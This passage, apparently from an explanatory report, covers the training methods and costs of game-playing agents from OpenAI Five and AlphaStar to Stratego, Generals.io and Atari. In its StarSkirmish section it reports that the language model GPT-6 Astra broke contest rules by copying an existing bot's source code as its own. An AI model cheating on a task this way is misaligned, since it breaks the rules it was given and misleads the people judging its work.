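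The agent could learn from wins alone, which surprised the researchers. It probably could because Dota 2 has an opponent and marching creeps, so even badly played games end with a winner. With reward shaping, the agent needed much less experience, but the experiment was too small to show whether an agent without it would ever have reached the champions' level.

### Opponents from the past, and a varied game

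An agent that plays only its latest copy can forget how to beat older strategies, because it no longer meets them. OpenAI Five therefore played 80% of its games against its current self and 20% against earlier versions. Every ten rounds of training, the program added a copy of the agent to the pool of past opponents and gave it a quality score equal to the highest there. When the current agent beat an old copy, that copy's score fell and the program chose it less often, so more of these games were against copies that could still win.

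OpenAI also varied the game itself during training. Its first one-on-one agent, in March 2017, beat other programs but got confused against humans. It began to beat people after OpenAI randomised the units' health, speed and starting level. For the full game, OpenAI randomised the strength of Roshan, a powerful monster that guards useful items. Early agents always lost to Roshan and learned to stay away, and they would have kept avoiding it after they became strong enough to win. In some training games Roshan now had almost no health, so the agent could discover the reward. OpenAI also penalised heroes for leaving their assigned part of the map, but a later test showed that this had made little difference.

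### 45,000 years of play

OpenAI reported that the Dota 2 engine takes milliseconds to compute one step, while a chess or Go engine takes nanoseconds. OpenAI ran each copy of the game at half of real-time speed, because that allowed slightly more than twice as many copies on the same machines. In total, OpenAI (2019) counted about 45,000 years of play, or 250 years per day of training. At half speed, that rate required about 180,000 games running at once.

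In June 2018 the system used 256 GPUs and 128,000 CPU cores, and it later used between 1,000 and 3,000 GPUs. GPUs that updated the network, GPUs that chose the heroes' actions, and CPUs that ran the game each accounted for about 30% of the cost, and everything else made up the remaining 10%. The agent read the game's internal data, such as positions and health, instead of the picture on the screen. Drawing every frame would have taken many times more compute.

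By the match against OG, the updates alone had used 770 petaFLOP/s-days of compute. One petaFLOP/s-day is 10^15 FLOPs per second for a day, so the total is about 6.7 × 10^22 FLOPs, nearly 7,000 times the compute in the worked example of the $110 agent.

### Ten months with one agent

The run lasted from June 30, 2018 to April 22, 2019, with about 180 days of actual training. During the run, Dota 2's publisher, Valve, changed the rules and added items, while OpenAI gave the agent new observations and actions. Starting again after every change would have cost too much, so OpenAI developed techniques, which it called surgery, for altering a network without losing what it had learned.

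The simplest case is a new observation, such as the time until a bonus item appears. A layer of the network multiplies its list of inputs x by a matrix W of parameters. OpenAI extended x by the new number and W by a column of zeros:

[W 0] · [x, x_new] = Wx.

Because the weights on the new inputs start at zero, the network's output doesn't change at first, and the agent plays no worse. Training then adjusts those weights if the new information is useful. Adding a new action needed more care. Hand-written rules had decided when to pay to revive a dead hero, and when OpenAI gave the agent that choice, it chose badly at first. Both teams began adapting to the bad decisions, so OpenAI reverted the change and reintroduced it gradually, starting with a small share of games.

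OpenAI performed more than 20 surgeries, about one every two weeks. The last came eight days before the match with OG, when it moved the agent to a new version of the game. Berner and colleagues estimate that restarting training after each major change would have taken 40 months instead of ten, though they acknowledge that they would have made fewer changes in that case.

To measure how much extra compute the original run had used, OpenAI then trained a second agent, Rerun, from scratch with the final network and rules. In two months and with 150 petaFLOP/s-days, about a fifth of the original compute, Rerun became strong enough to beat the final OpenAI Five in over 98% of games. At 10% utilisation, Rerun's network updates would cost about $140,000 on H100s at the November 2026 price, not counting the 51,200 CPUs that ran the game. OpenAI could not have started with Rerun, because it found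 the final design during the original ten-month run.

### What held the Dota 2 agent back

OpenAI attributed its victory in 2019, after its defeats in 2018, to eight times more training compute. The newer version beat the older one in 99.9% of games, although they played under rules that only the newer one had trained on. The design had also changed. Three days after the defeats, OpenAI doubled the size of the network's memory layer, which increased the network from 44 million to 157 million parameters, and it kept improving the observations through the winter. The losing agent had used roughly 100 petaFLOP/s-days of compute and Rerun used only 150, so the better design accounts for a good part of the improvement.

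Smaller experiments by Berner and colleagues give cleaner evidence, although they cover only the first week or so of training at an eighth of Rerun's scale. Training the network on each frame two or three times halved the speed of learning, and with about six uses per frame the agent stayed weaker than the hand-written program. Adding machines to play extra games, which produced more fresh frames than the network could use, helped slightly. Frames that were only a few minutes out of date slowed learning noticeably. The agent needed a constant supply of fresh experience, which OpenAI could get by renting more computers.

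Larger batches gave diminishing returns, however. Learning from eight times as many frames per update made early training only about 2.5 times faster, so reaching the same level took about three times as many frames. Berner and colleagues saw signs that larger batches help more as the agent improves.

OpenAI never lifted the restriction that limited the agent to 17 of the game's 117 heroes. Early in training, a pool of 80 heroes slowed learning by only about 20%. But when OpenAI tried to extend the mature agent's pool to 25, its play with the new heroes reached about the 95th percentile of human players and then improved too slowly to be ready for the match with OG. OpenAI did not find out why before the project ended.

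OpenAI then let the public play against the agent for four days, and it won 99.4% of 7,257 games. Opponents abandoned 3,140 of those games, sometimes before play started, but the agent's win rate without them was still 99.0%. Twenty-nine teams won a total of 42 games against it. OpenAI retired the agent afterward, but had already used the same training system to teach a robot hand to turn a block.

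### StarCraft II: a million recorded games

StarCraft II is a war game in which two players gather resources, build bases and command up to hundreds of units. Each player picks one of three races, Terran, Protoss or Zerg, which have different units and need different strategies. In 2017, DeepMind and the game's publisher, Blizzard, released software that let researchers train agents on the game, according to *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (2025). DeepMind's agent, AlphaStar, reached the level of top human players in 2019.

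AlphaStar's basic reward was +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, with no discount for distance in time. DeepMind relied on human games instead of reward shaping, such as points for gold or towers in Dota 2. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues illustrate why human games were needed in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*. If an agent that has learned to fight well with ground units tries building aircraft, it will use them badly and lose more often, so training pushes it back to ground units. To find out that aircraft are good, it would have to carry out thousands of precise steps to build them and use them well, before it had any reason to.

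The first stage of training was imitation learning on 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%. DeepMind then refined the agents on 16,000 games won by very strong players. Before any reinforcement learning, the agents were better than 84% of human players.

DeepMind kept using the human games during reinforcement learning. It penalised the agent whenever its choices drifted too far from those of the imitation agent. In some games it also gave the agent an extra reward for following a human strategy, described by the first 20 buildings and units a player made and by what else the player built. An agent that has to try an air strategy in some of its games will eventually become good at it.

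Vinyals and colleagues tested each use of the human games by removing them, in a simplified setting with one map, one race and shorter training. They rated the agents on an Elo scale where a program that does nothing scores 0:

| Training | Elo |
| --- | --- |
| Reinforcement learning without human games | 149 |
| Imitation learning only | 936 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 1,020 |
| The same, with a penalty for drifting from human play | 1,400 |
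| The same, with rewards for following human strategies | 1,540 |

The game's built-in "very easy" opponent scored 418 on this scale, so the agent trained without human games was rated below an opponent meant for beginners. Starting reinforcement learning from an agent trained by imitation raised the rating by 871 Elo, and using the human games throughout training added another 520.

These results show that AlphaStar needed human games when it trained on a win-or-lose reward for a limited number of steps, but StarCraft II might be learnable without them under other conditions. OpenAI Five learned a comparably complex game without human games, but it had a detailed list of rewards and far more practice than the agents in this test. Later work on Generals.io, a much smaller real-time game, succeeded without human games or a league.

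### The league

Strategies in StarCraft II can beat one another in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. An agent that plays only against its latest version may cycle through these strategies without getting stronger overall. DeepMind addressed this with a league, a growing collection of agents and saved copies that play one another.

The league trained 12 agents at once. Three main agents, one per race, were meant to face humans. Three "main exploiters" played only against the main agents, looking for weaknesses. Once a main exploiter beat all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or ran out of time, the program saved a copy and reset the exploiter to the imitation agent to look for something new. Six "league exploiters" looked for strategies that no one in the league could beat. An exploiter could be useful without being good in general, because a main agent that kept losing to an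 odd attack had to learn a defence.

A main agent spent 35% of its games on ordinary self-play and 50% on past players from the whole league. The other 15% went on exploiters and on old opponents it could no longer beat. The program chose mostly past players that the agent found hard to beat. If the agent beats a past player with probability w, the chance of drawing that player is proportional to (1 − w)^p, where a larger p favors hard opponents more strongly. With p = 2 and three past players that the agent beats 50%, 90% and 100% of the time, the weights are 0.25, 0.01 and 0, so the agent plays about 96% of its games against past players with the first and none with the last.

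In the simplified setting, adding main exploiters raised the main agents from 1,540 to 1,693 Elo, and adding league exploiters raised them to 1,824. Matchmaking affected reliability more than average strength. Plain self-play reached 1,519 Elo, almost as much as the mixture, but its lowest win rate against its own earlier versions averaged 46%, compared with about 70% for the mixture.

### What AlphaStar cost and what smaller budgets bought

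Each of the 12 agents trained for 44 days on 32 TPUs, or about 400,000 TPU-hours in total. Each also ran 16,000 matches at once on about 4,200 processor cores, so the whole league ran nearly 200,000 at once. According to DeepMind (2019), the run started only from the imitation agents and did not build on earlier experiments, so its total, unlike OpenAI Five's, includes no training under abandoned designs. It also leaves out any compute DeepMind used to find the design.

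DeepMind then entered the agents on Blizzard's public ranking system under anonymous accounts. The agents had to move a camera to see the details of the map, as humans do, and could take at most 22 actions in five seconds. Their ratings were 6,275 for Protoss, 6,048 for Terran and 5,835 for Zerg, which put them above 99.8% of ranked players and in Grandmaster, the top league. Each agent played only 30 games for the final rating, and opponents could not study the agents because the accounts were anonymous. The result is therefore weak evidence of how they would have done against a professional who had weeks to prepare, as Shin Jin-seo did against KataGo.

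The recorded games were public, so any group could have repeated the imitation stage, and later projects show how much the rest of the training added. *Applying supervised and reinforcement learning methods to create neural-network-based agents* (2021) used a similar method on a small budget, with one map and no league. Reinforcement learning improved on the imitation agent in all three of its experiments, and one agent trained only against the built-in "easy" opponent did moderately well against the "hard" one. But each run took several days, which limited how many the project could try, and the finished agents could compete only with some of the built-in opponents. *TStarBot-X* (2020) was a larger project, with a league, new types of exploiter and some hand-written rules to guide the agent, but it used far less compute than AlphaStar. Its developers reported that it could compete with expert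 human players, but they had no access to the official ranking system, so its level is hard to compare with AlphaStar's.

For StarCraft II, reinforcement learning could not replace human games as training data at the scale DeepMind tested. Those games were plentiful and free, so the limit was the compute needed for a league, which is where the smaller projects fell behind.

### A language model writes the player

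In StarSkirmish, a 2026 contest run by the programmer Kai McPheeters, each language model has one hour to write a program that plays the Protoss race in Brood War, the 1998 expansion of the original StarCraft. The programs then play one another and programs by human experts. The models need no recorded matches or years of self-play, because their earlier training already covered programming and strategy.

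Clubic's *GPT-6 Astra a tenté de tricher à StarCraft* reported that by October 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 were almost level at the top of the language models. No model had scored above the reference of 100 points, set by Stardust, a program Bruce Nielsen wrote in 2020. Programs like Stardust were weaker than good human players, at least as of 2019, when Vinyals and colleagues noted that no StarCraft program had beaten even strong amateurs.

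In a longer contest, GPT-6 Astra downloaded Stardust's code and used it as its own. According to Bauer's *GPT-6 Astra schummelt bei StarCraft-Experiment und kopiert einfach einen bestehenden Bot*, the rules allowed practice games against existing programs but forbade reading their source code. McPheeters restored the model's earlier code and let it continue. La Nación's *Pusieron a un bot de GPT-6 Astra a jugar al StarCraft* (2026) reports that the model's own program then beat several top-level opponents, leaving only Pluto to play. If that progress was the model's own work, the one-hour limit probably explains part of the gap in the main ranking.

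### Minecraft: video without the key presses

Minecraft has no opponent and no final score. Players explore a world made of blocks, collect materials and build things. To mine diamonds, a player has to chop wood, make a table and a wooden pickaxe, dig stone, make a stone pickaxe, find iron ore, build a furnace, smelt the ore, make an iron pickaxe and find diamonds deep underground. Even the first step is hard to complete by random play, because breaking a block of wood requires holding down the same button for a few seconds while looking at the same spot.

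People have uploaded enormous amounts of Minecraft video, which shows all these steps. But the video does not record which keys the player pressed, and imitation learning needs those actions. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) found a way to recover them. OpenAI hired contractors to play while software recorded their keys and mouse movements. It used these recordings to train an inverse dynamics model, a network that infers from a stretch of video which action the player took in the middle of it.

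Working out which action a player took is much easier than deciding what to do next, because the network can see the frames after the action. If the inventory is open in one frame and closed in the next, the player must have pressed a key to close it. An agent has to choose the key before it sees the result. OpenAI's labeller looked at 128 frames, about half before the action and half after. Trained on only 2,000 hours of recorded play, it identified more than 90% of actions correctly, according to *GROOT* (2023), a later Minecraft project that used the same kind of labeller to learn from raw video.

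OpenAI then ran the labeller over about 70,000 hours of online video and trained an agent to imitate the labelled play. The contractors earned about $20 an hour, so their 2,000 hours of recordings cost around $40,000. OpenAI spent about $160,000 on contractors in all, including recordings for other purposes, and estimated that $2,000 worth of recordings would have been enough for most of its results. The imitation stage used 720 V100 GPUs for nine days, or about 155,000 GPU-hours. Even at $1 per GPU-hour, that is almost four times what the labelled recordings cost.

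Imitation taught the agent common habits such as chopping trees and making simple tools, but not how to make diamond tools. OpenAI then used reinforcement learning, with a reward for each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe. An agent that started from random parameters earned almost nothing, even with a reward for every item. An agent that started from the general video model got further but stalled before the pickaxe. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that the video model often failed to finish crafting items, and that its developers suspected this was the main reason. To fix this, OpenAI trained the model further on videos of the early part of the game before applying reinforcement learning. The final agent made a diamond pickaxe in about 2.5% of its ten-minute games. It used the mouse and keyboard as a human would, including dragging items around in menus.

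This last stage took six days, 80 GPUs and nearly 57,000 CPUs, and produced 16.8 billion frames, about 27 years of play. OpenAI had been missing recorded actions. The evidence is that the agent with a random start failed even with billions of frames available, because it had nothing to guide its choice of actions.

### Diamonds without human data

*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, published by Danijar Hafner and colleagues in 2023, introduced DreamerV3, which found diamonds in Minecraft without any human recordings. DreamerV3 learns a world model, a network that predicts what will happen after each action. It trains mostly on those predictions, so each real frame supports many imagined ones. It earned one point for each of 12 milestones, from the first log of wood to the first diamond. Each run lasted 100 million steps, about 58 days of play, on a single GPU.

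That is less than a hundredth of the frames in OpenAI's last stage, but the two tasks differ, so the comparison doesn't show that the video was unnecessary. DreamerV3 could craft an item with one action instead of moving a cursor through a menu, and its developers made blocks break much faster, so it didn't have to hold a button down for seconds. It also had to find only one diamond, while OpenAI's agent had to collect three and make a pickaxe from them. DreamerV3 does show that an agent can explore Minecraft successfully without human data, and on a single GPU, when it has a simpler set of actions, frequent rewards and a method that learns more from each frame.

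### Newer agents that learn from gameplay

OpenAI's approach needs a new labeller, and so new contractors, for each game. Nvidia's NitroGen, which appeared around the start of 2026, avoided this by using videos from streamers. Many streamers show a small picture of their controller in a corner of the screen, with buttons that light up as they press them. The researchers trained software to read the actions from that picture, and so collected 40,000 hours of labelled play from more than 1,000 games without paying anyone to play. When they adapted the resulting agent to a game it had never seen, it succeeded up to 52% more often than an agent trained on that game from scratch.

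Google DeepMind's SIMA 2, announced in November 2025, was first trained on human demonstrations with written descriptions, and it used the company's language model Gemini to understand instructions. In new games it could then improve through its own attempts, without more human recordings or hand-written rewards, because Gemini proposed tasks and judged the results. The agent can therefore learn only what Gemini can recognise as success.

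## Stratego and Generals.io: top-level play for a few thousand dollars

Stratego and Generals.io are war games in which, as in StarCraft II, each player sees only part of the opponent's position. Their rules are simple enough for a small team to reproduce exactly on a GPU, and in each game a university group reached superhuman play on a budget far below OpenAI's or DeepMind's.

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces on a 10×10 board: a Flag, six Bombs and 33 movable pieces of different ranks. The players then take turns moving one piece. When a piece moves onto an enemy piece, both players see what the two pieces are, and the higher rank usually survives. A player wins by capturing the enemy Flag. A player can arrange the pieces in more than 10^33 ways, while a Texas hold'em player can hold only 1,326 different hands.

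### Why self-play goes round in circles

The value of a move in Stratego depends on how often the player makes it, including in situations that look the same to the opponent. A player who always does the same thing reveals their hidden pieces, and a bluff works only if it is fairly rare. In Go, by contrast, a player who has found the best move can play it every time.

Matching pennies is the simplest game with this property. Two players each choose heads or tails in secret. The matcher wins if the coins are the same, and the dodger wins if they differ. Suppose both learn by self-play, and the dodger shows heads slightly too often. The matcher learns to show heads more, so the dodger learns to show tails, so the matcher switches to tails, and so on. The only stable solution is for both to choose heads exactly half the time. This is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player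 gains by deviating alone. Ordinary self-play cycles around it without settling. AlphaStar's league dealt with such cycles by training against a large collection of opponents, which is expensive.

### DeepNash: 5.5 billion games

DeepMind's Stratego agent, DeepNash, changed the learning rule instead. Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, describe a method that adds a charge to the reward. A player who chooses action a with probability π(a) pays

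η × log(π(a) / π_ref(a)),

where π_ref is a reference strategy and η sets the size of the charge. The opponent receives the payment, and pays a similar charge in return. Drifting away from the reference now costs something, which damps the circling, and learning settles at a fixed point. That point is not yet the equilibrium of the real game, so the method makes it the new reference and starts again.

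In the matching pennies example, both players start with a reference of 99.9% heads and η is 0.2. Learning first settles at 89.6% heads for one player and 26.3% for the other. Repeating the process with those values as the new reference gives about 47% and 39%, and a third round gives 48% and 50%.

DeepNash did this with a neural network, replacing the reference about 160 times. Training took 7.21 million updates on 768 games each, or about 5.5 billion games, and used 1,024 TPU nodes. DeepNash did not search before moving, because the search methods that worked for poker keep track of every hand the opponent might hold, which is impractical in Stratego.

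Even after training, the network always gave bad moves a nonzero probability, so over hundreds of moves a patient opponent could wait for a blunder. DeepMind therefore removed moves with a probability below 3% and added hand-written rules, one of which used a short lookahead to block obvious mistakes.

In April 2022, DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked matches on Gravon, an online games platform, and came third in both Gravon's 2022 and all-time rankings. Sokota and colleagues argue that these results overstate DeepNash's strength. Most strong players had left Gravon by then, and DeepNash's opponents did not know they were facing a program with a fixed strategy. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9. Its losses included games against most of the highest-ranked players who tried it.

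### Ataraxos: a weaker pull and smaller steps

Ataraxos, the Stratego agent that Sokota and colleagues built at four American universities, also uses a penalty to stop the circling. DeepNash used a fixed penalty weight and a fixed learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the network, and changed the reference. Ataraxos keeps one reference for its moves, which is close to random play, and lowers the penalty weight and the learning rate together. In training round t, the penalty weight is 0.05 / t^0.3. The learning rate is 0.5 / t^1.1, kept between 0.000005 and 0.0001. Over about 42,000 rounds, the penalty weight falls roughly 24-fold and the learning rate 20-fold.

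A strong pull towards random play makes large steps safe, so the agent improves quickly at first. The same pull also keeps it from playing very well, so the pull has to weaken over time, and the steps have to shrink with it or the circling would return. The agent stayed underdeveloped when the team weakened the pull too slowly. Weakening it too fast led to rapid improvement, but the agent then lost the variety in its play and became easy to exploit.

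Ataraxos also searches before each move. Infobae's *Una IA le ganó al mejor jugador de Stratego de la historia* (2026) quotes the co-developer Gabriele Farina as saying that poker techniques could not scale to Stratego's "explosion" of possible worlds. Ataraxos samples a few of those worlds instead of tracking them all:

1. A second network guesses the opponent's hidden pieces. It learned to do so from self-play games, where the true answer is available.
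2. The program draws some complete guesses from this network. With 20 legal moves it would draw about 50.
3. It tries every legal move against every guess and plays each of these roughly 1,000 games forward for 40 moves, then averages the network's estimates of who is winning.
4. It treats the averages as one more training update, applied only to this decision, and picks a move at random from the updated probabilities.

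This search takes about 1.26 seconds on one H100 and adds 123 Elo, equivalent to an expected score of 67% against the same agent without search. When the team replaced the learned guesses with ones that assumed random play, the gain fell to 53 Elo. When they let the search depart freely from the network's move probabilities, the agent became 362 Elo weaker than with no search, because the search exploited quirks of the agent's network that other opponents do not share.

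In July 2025, Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer of the Netherlands, a four-time world champion who has been ranked first for more than 600 weeks, according to Clubic's *Après les échecs et le Go, l'IA fait tomber Stratego* (2026). Ataraxos won 15, lost 1 and drew 4. The series lasted three weeks, which gave Niemeijer time to look for weaknesses, and he knew the program would not adapt to him. At that year's world championship, Ataraxos won 38 of 40 demonstration games.

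### Where the saving came from

The team trained the playing networks on 16 H100s for a week, or 2,688 GPU-hours, and the guessing network on 4 H100s for four days, or 384 GPU-hours. At the November 2026 median price of $3.92 per GPU-hour, the total 3,072 GPU-hours would cost about $12,000. Sokota and colleagues put the cost at under $8,000, because H100s were cheaper in 2025.

| | DeepNash | Ataraxos |
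| --- | --- | --- |
| Training hardware | 1,024 TPU nodes for 2 to 3 months | 16 H100s for 7 days, then 4 for 4 days |
| Self-play games | 5.5 billion | 163 million |
| Training examples | 5 to 10 trillion | about 50 billion |
| Price at 2025 rates | $3 million to $4.5 million | under $8,000 |

Sokota and colleagues estimate that their agent used roughly 1/500 of DeepNash's compute cost, 1/30 of its games and 1/100 of its training examples. The cost of DeepNash is approximate because one of its developers recalled the training time and chip type from memory. The two agents have never played each other because, according to DeepMind, DeepNash's code no longer runs.

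If DeepNash's cost had fallen only in proportion to the number of training examples, it would still have been $30,000 to $45,000. The remaining factor of about five came from newer chips and a simulator that runs on the GPU, which made each example cheaper to process. So most of the saving came from the better learning method. The two sources of savings overlap a little because Ataraxos, like the Generals.io agent, trains on only a selected quarter or less of its moves, which cut the time per round by a factor of about 2.5 and let it learn more from each game.

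The simulator was designed for about 10 million board updates per second. It saves memory by reconstructing what a player saw at an earlier move instead of storing every observation.

The same approach worked in three other games with hidden information:

| Game | GPU-hours | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Barrage Stratego (8 pieces each) | 1,200 on H100s | won all four 50-game series against three two-time world champions |
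| *Dou dizhu*, a Chinese card game of one player against two | 224 on H100s | beat the two best earlier programs |
| Hanabi, a cooperative card game | 72 on an L40, a cheaper chip, for each number of players | highest scores yet with two to five players |

For two-player Hanabi, Ataraxos used about a hundredth of the compute used for the previous best result. These games depend on bluffing, teamwork and cooperation to different degrees, so the low cost is unlikely to be specific to Stratego.

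### Generals.io: a GPU waiting for games

In Generals.io, two players spread their armies over a grid of up to 23×23 cells and try to capture the opponent's base, called the general. Each sees only the cells next to their own territory, so at first neither knows where the other's general is.

Matej Straka's first Generals.io agent was a master's thesis project. In Charles University's *Superhuman Generals.io agent from self-play reinforcement learning*, Straka recalls that its simulator ran about 3,500 steps per second on a CPU while the GPU sat mostly idle. An untrained agent almost never captured a general, so learning from wins alone would have taken far too long at that speed. Straka therefore first trained the agent to imitate strong players in 16,320 games, then added rewards for being ahead in land, army and castles, and a small pool of past opponents. The agent reached the top 25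 on the public ladder and won 54.8% of 529 games against Human.exe, the strongest program of hand-written rules.

Straka came to see all three additions as ways to make up for too little experience. For the second agent, the team rewrote the simulator and measured the new code as 78 times faster than the old on the same 64-thread CPU machine. Moving it to one H200 GPU made it another 63 times faster, reaching 42.8 million frames per second. They then dropped the human games, the extra rewards and the pool. The new agent played only against its current self and received +1 for a win and −1 for a loss.

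The agent still had to find a first win, so the team started the two generals 2 to 6 cells apart, where even random moves sometimes capture one. Whenever the agent won at least 60% of 512 test games against a random player, training moved to a greater distance, in five stages, until the generals were 17 to 28 cells apart as in the real game. The agent's input also included some hand-designed memory features, such as where it had last seen enemy units.

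The final run took seven days on four H200s. It had used about 40 billion frames, or 66,000 per second, when it produced the version the team deployed. At its top speed, the simulator could have produced these frames in about 16 minutes, so nearly all of the week was spent on the network's calculations. Eight of the 64-thread machines running the old simulator could also have kept up in principle, although passing data between CPU and GPU would have slowed them.

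### Two months on the public ladder

One fixed version of the agent played on the Generals.io ladder from April to June 2026. It ranked first in all ten weekly standings and won 946 of 1,147 rated games. Its records against the two highest-rated humans, including later games up to September, were 189–67 and 32–18. It also won all 13 rated games against Human.exe.

This is stronger evidence than AlphaStar's 30 anonymous games per agent, because the leading players knew they were facing a program and one of them played it 256 times. The margin over the second player is less certain, since he won 18 of 50 games. When Straka and colleagues recalculated everyone's ratings from the two months of ladder games, the agent came first under all six rating formulas they tried. Its lead over players with at least 100 games was statistically clear under all but the formula that gives most weight to a player's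 latest results.

The team also released its code, and others soon built on it. By the time Straka wrote about the project, the agent had dropped to second on the ladder.

### What the agent could do without

Extra rewards for land and army still helped at first. In a test of four runs with these rewards and four without, the agents that received them led by 150 Elo after 24 hours on one GPU. After 48 hours the lead had fallen to 90 Elo, and two of the four pairs were level. Straka and colleagues expect the gap to narrow further with more training, but they did not run the comparison at full scale. The test therefore supports only the limited claim that shaped rewards like those of OpenAI Five reduce the experience an agent needs, and that an agent with enough experience can reach the top without them.

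One addition that took very little compute did help. The team deployed a running average of the network's parameters over roughly the last thousand rounds instead of the latest version. The averaged network beat the latest version at every checkpoint from round 4,000 onwards, by a mean of 65 Elo and by 32 at the end. This is likely because the latest version has adapted to playing against itself, while the averaged one retains some defences against older styles of play.

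The two projects disagree somewhat about the schedule for shrinking the learning steps. Sokota and colleagues found it crucial in Stratego, while Straka and colleagues got similar results from three differently shaped schedules. They ran each schedule only once, and all three shrank the steps over time, so the results show only that the exact curve matters little. Straka and colleagues also cite a study by Rudolph and colleagues, in which specialised algorithms for games with hidden information failed to outperform ordinary reinforcement learning across more than 7,000 training runs.

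### What the low prices leave out

The 672 GPU-hours of the final Generals.io run would cost about $2,600 at the H100's median price. They would cost $1,400 at the cheapest H200 offer of November 2026 and $9,300 at the most expensive. Straka and colleagues list another 2,878 GPU-hours for the experiments they published, so the final run was 19% of the compute they report.

Salaries are probably larger than either figure. If, for illustration, the six Stratego researchers had each spent one year on the project at $100,000, their time would have cost 75 times as much as the training run.

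The cost of the earlier research is harder to estimate. Ataraxos builds on several years of published theory about learning in games with hidden information. The Generals.io agent took its network design from Ataraxos's public code, along with the idea of training on selected moves and an odd-looking setting of 0.267 that limits the size of each update. Straka says most of the other settings were defaults or educated guesses, which a team can rely on only when someone else has already found values that work.

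The comparison with DeepNash still holds, because its $3 million to $4.5 million also covers only the final training run. But the few thousand dollars paid for repeating a success with a known method, and the first success cost more.

### Games that cannot run on a GPU

Sokota and colleagues limit their claim to problems "for which fast, accurate simulators can be constructed". Many commercial games do not qualify, because their engines are large, secret and written for ordinary processors. At the Generals.io website's pace of two turns per second, 40 billion frames would take about 630 years to play.

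How much a slow game engine adds to the cost of training depends on how much compute the network needs. The processors that ran Dota 2 made up about 30% of OpenAI Five's cost, so an instant engine would have saved at most that much. OpenAI saved more on Rerun through better network design and settled rules. The Stratego methods might therefore make training cheaper even in a game with a slow engine, as long as developers can run many copies of it at once. Neither team has tested this.

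A rewritten game also has to be correct, because an agent will learn any mistake in the rules. Straka and colleagues replayed 10,000 recorded games, with more than six million moves, and their simulator matched the official engine on every cell after every turn. They could do this because the website sends its replay engine to the player's browser and stores every ranked game.

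## Atari and Craftax: exchanging experience for computation

The Generals.io agent learned from tens of billions of frames, which a fast simulator generated with very little computation. When frames are scarce or expensive, developers can instead use more computation on each one. Researchers have measured how far this works mostly on Atari games, where they limit the number of frames by choice, since the simulator can run for as long as they like.

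The games come from the Atari 2600, a home console of the late 1970s and 1980s. The agent sees the screen and chooses joystick and button presses. The console draws 60 images per second, and agents usually choose one action for every four images. Atari researchers call each image a frame and each action a step, so one frame in earlier sections corresponds to four Atari frames.

### From 39 days of play to 53 years

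DeepMind's DQN, the first agent to reach human level on many Atari games, trained on 200 million frames of each game, or about 39 days of play. Later agents scored higher, largely by using more frames, and *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* (2021) found that the largest frame budgets doubled about every seven months. MuZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero, used 20 billion frames per game in 2019. Agent57, which in 2020 became the first agent to beat the human reference score in all 57 standard games, used 100 billion, equivalent to 52.7 years of play according to *Generalized Data Distribution Iteration* (2022).

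Training got faster over the same years because DeepMind ran many copies of the game at once. DQN took 9.5 days per game and MuZero took 12 hours, although it used 40 TPUs. The simulator took so little compute to run that developers had little reason to use fewer frames. The 200-million-frame budget is still in use for hard games, for instance in *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026).

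### Two hours to learn a game

The Atari 100k benchmark limits an agent to 100,000 steps on each of 26 games, or 111 minutes of play per game. The human tester who set the reference scores also had about two hours of practice. The benchmark excludes games that need advanced exploration or a long memory.

Researchers convert each result to a human-normalised score:

(agent's score − random play's score) / (human's score − random play's score).

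On the human-normalized scale, random play scores 0 and the human player 1. In Breakout, random play earns 1.7 points and the human 30.5, so an agent with 414.1 points scores 14.3. In Private Eye, the human earns 69,571 points, and the same agent, with 97, scores 0.001. A few games like Breakout can dominate the mean, so researchers also report the median and the interquartile mean, which drops the top and bottom quarters of all runs and averages the rest.

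### Using each frame many times

DQN and its descendants learn to estimate Q(s, a), the total future reward to expect after taking action a in situation s. They keep past steps in a store called a replay buffer. Each update draws a small batch of steps from the store and moves the network's estimates towards

r + γ × max Q(s′, a′),

where r is the reward that followed, s′ is the next situation, the maximum is over the actions a′ available there, and γ discounts future rewards as it did in Dota 2. The target includes the network's own estimate of what comes next. As that estimate improves, an old step can teach the network something new, so it pays to use the step again.

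*Bigger, Better, Faster* (Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2023) describes BBF, an agent that makes eight updates for every step, whereas DQN made one for every four steps. Both draw 32 stored steps per update, so on average BBF learns from each step about 256 times and DQN about eight times.

Most agents get worse with this much reuse, because the network fits its early experience too closely and then struggles to learn from anything later. BBF therefore partly resets its network every 40,000 updates, or about 20 times in a run. It sets the last layers back to random numbers and moves the image-processing layers halfway towards random numbers. It keeps the stored steps, so the network can relearn from them. After each reset, BBF first learns from ten steps of actual rewards plus its own estimate of what follows, then shortens the ten steps to three, because longer stretches make learning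 faster but less accurate. Meanwhile it raises γ from 0.97 to 0.997, which extends its horizon from about 2 seconds to about 22.

BBF could then benefit from a bigger network, with 15 layers that are each four times the standard width. SR-SPR, the agent it builds on, performed much worse as its network grew. BBF also learns to predict its own internal representation of future frames. These predictions provide feedback on every frame, even in the many games where rewards are rare, and BBF's scores fell substantially when Schwarzer and colleagues removed them. On a test with all 55 games, BBF roughly matched DQN with 1/500 of the experience.

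### Practising in a learned game

An agent can also learn a model of the game, as DreamerV3 did in Minecraft, and spend compute on practising or planning inside the model. MuZero runs a search like AlphaZero's, but in a model that it has learned, because it has no access to the rules. In two hours of play, however, it learned too poor a model and reached a median of only 0.227. In *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021), Ye, Liu and colleagues introduced EfficientZero, which made three changes to MuZero and reached a median of 1.090. They then removed the changes one at a time:

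- MuZero's model learns only from rewards, value estimates and move probabilities, which amount to a few numbers per step. EfficientZero also trains the model so that its predicted next state matches the network's encoding of the next real frame, which gives it hundreds of numbers to learn from. Without this, the median fell to 0.340.
- It is easy to see in Pong that a player who stands still will miss the ball, but hard to say at which step the point will be lost. EfficientZero predicts the total reward over several steps instead of the reward at each one. Without this, the median fell to 0.552.
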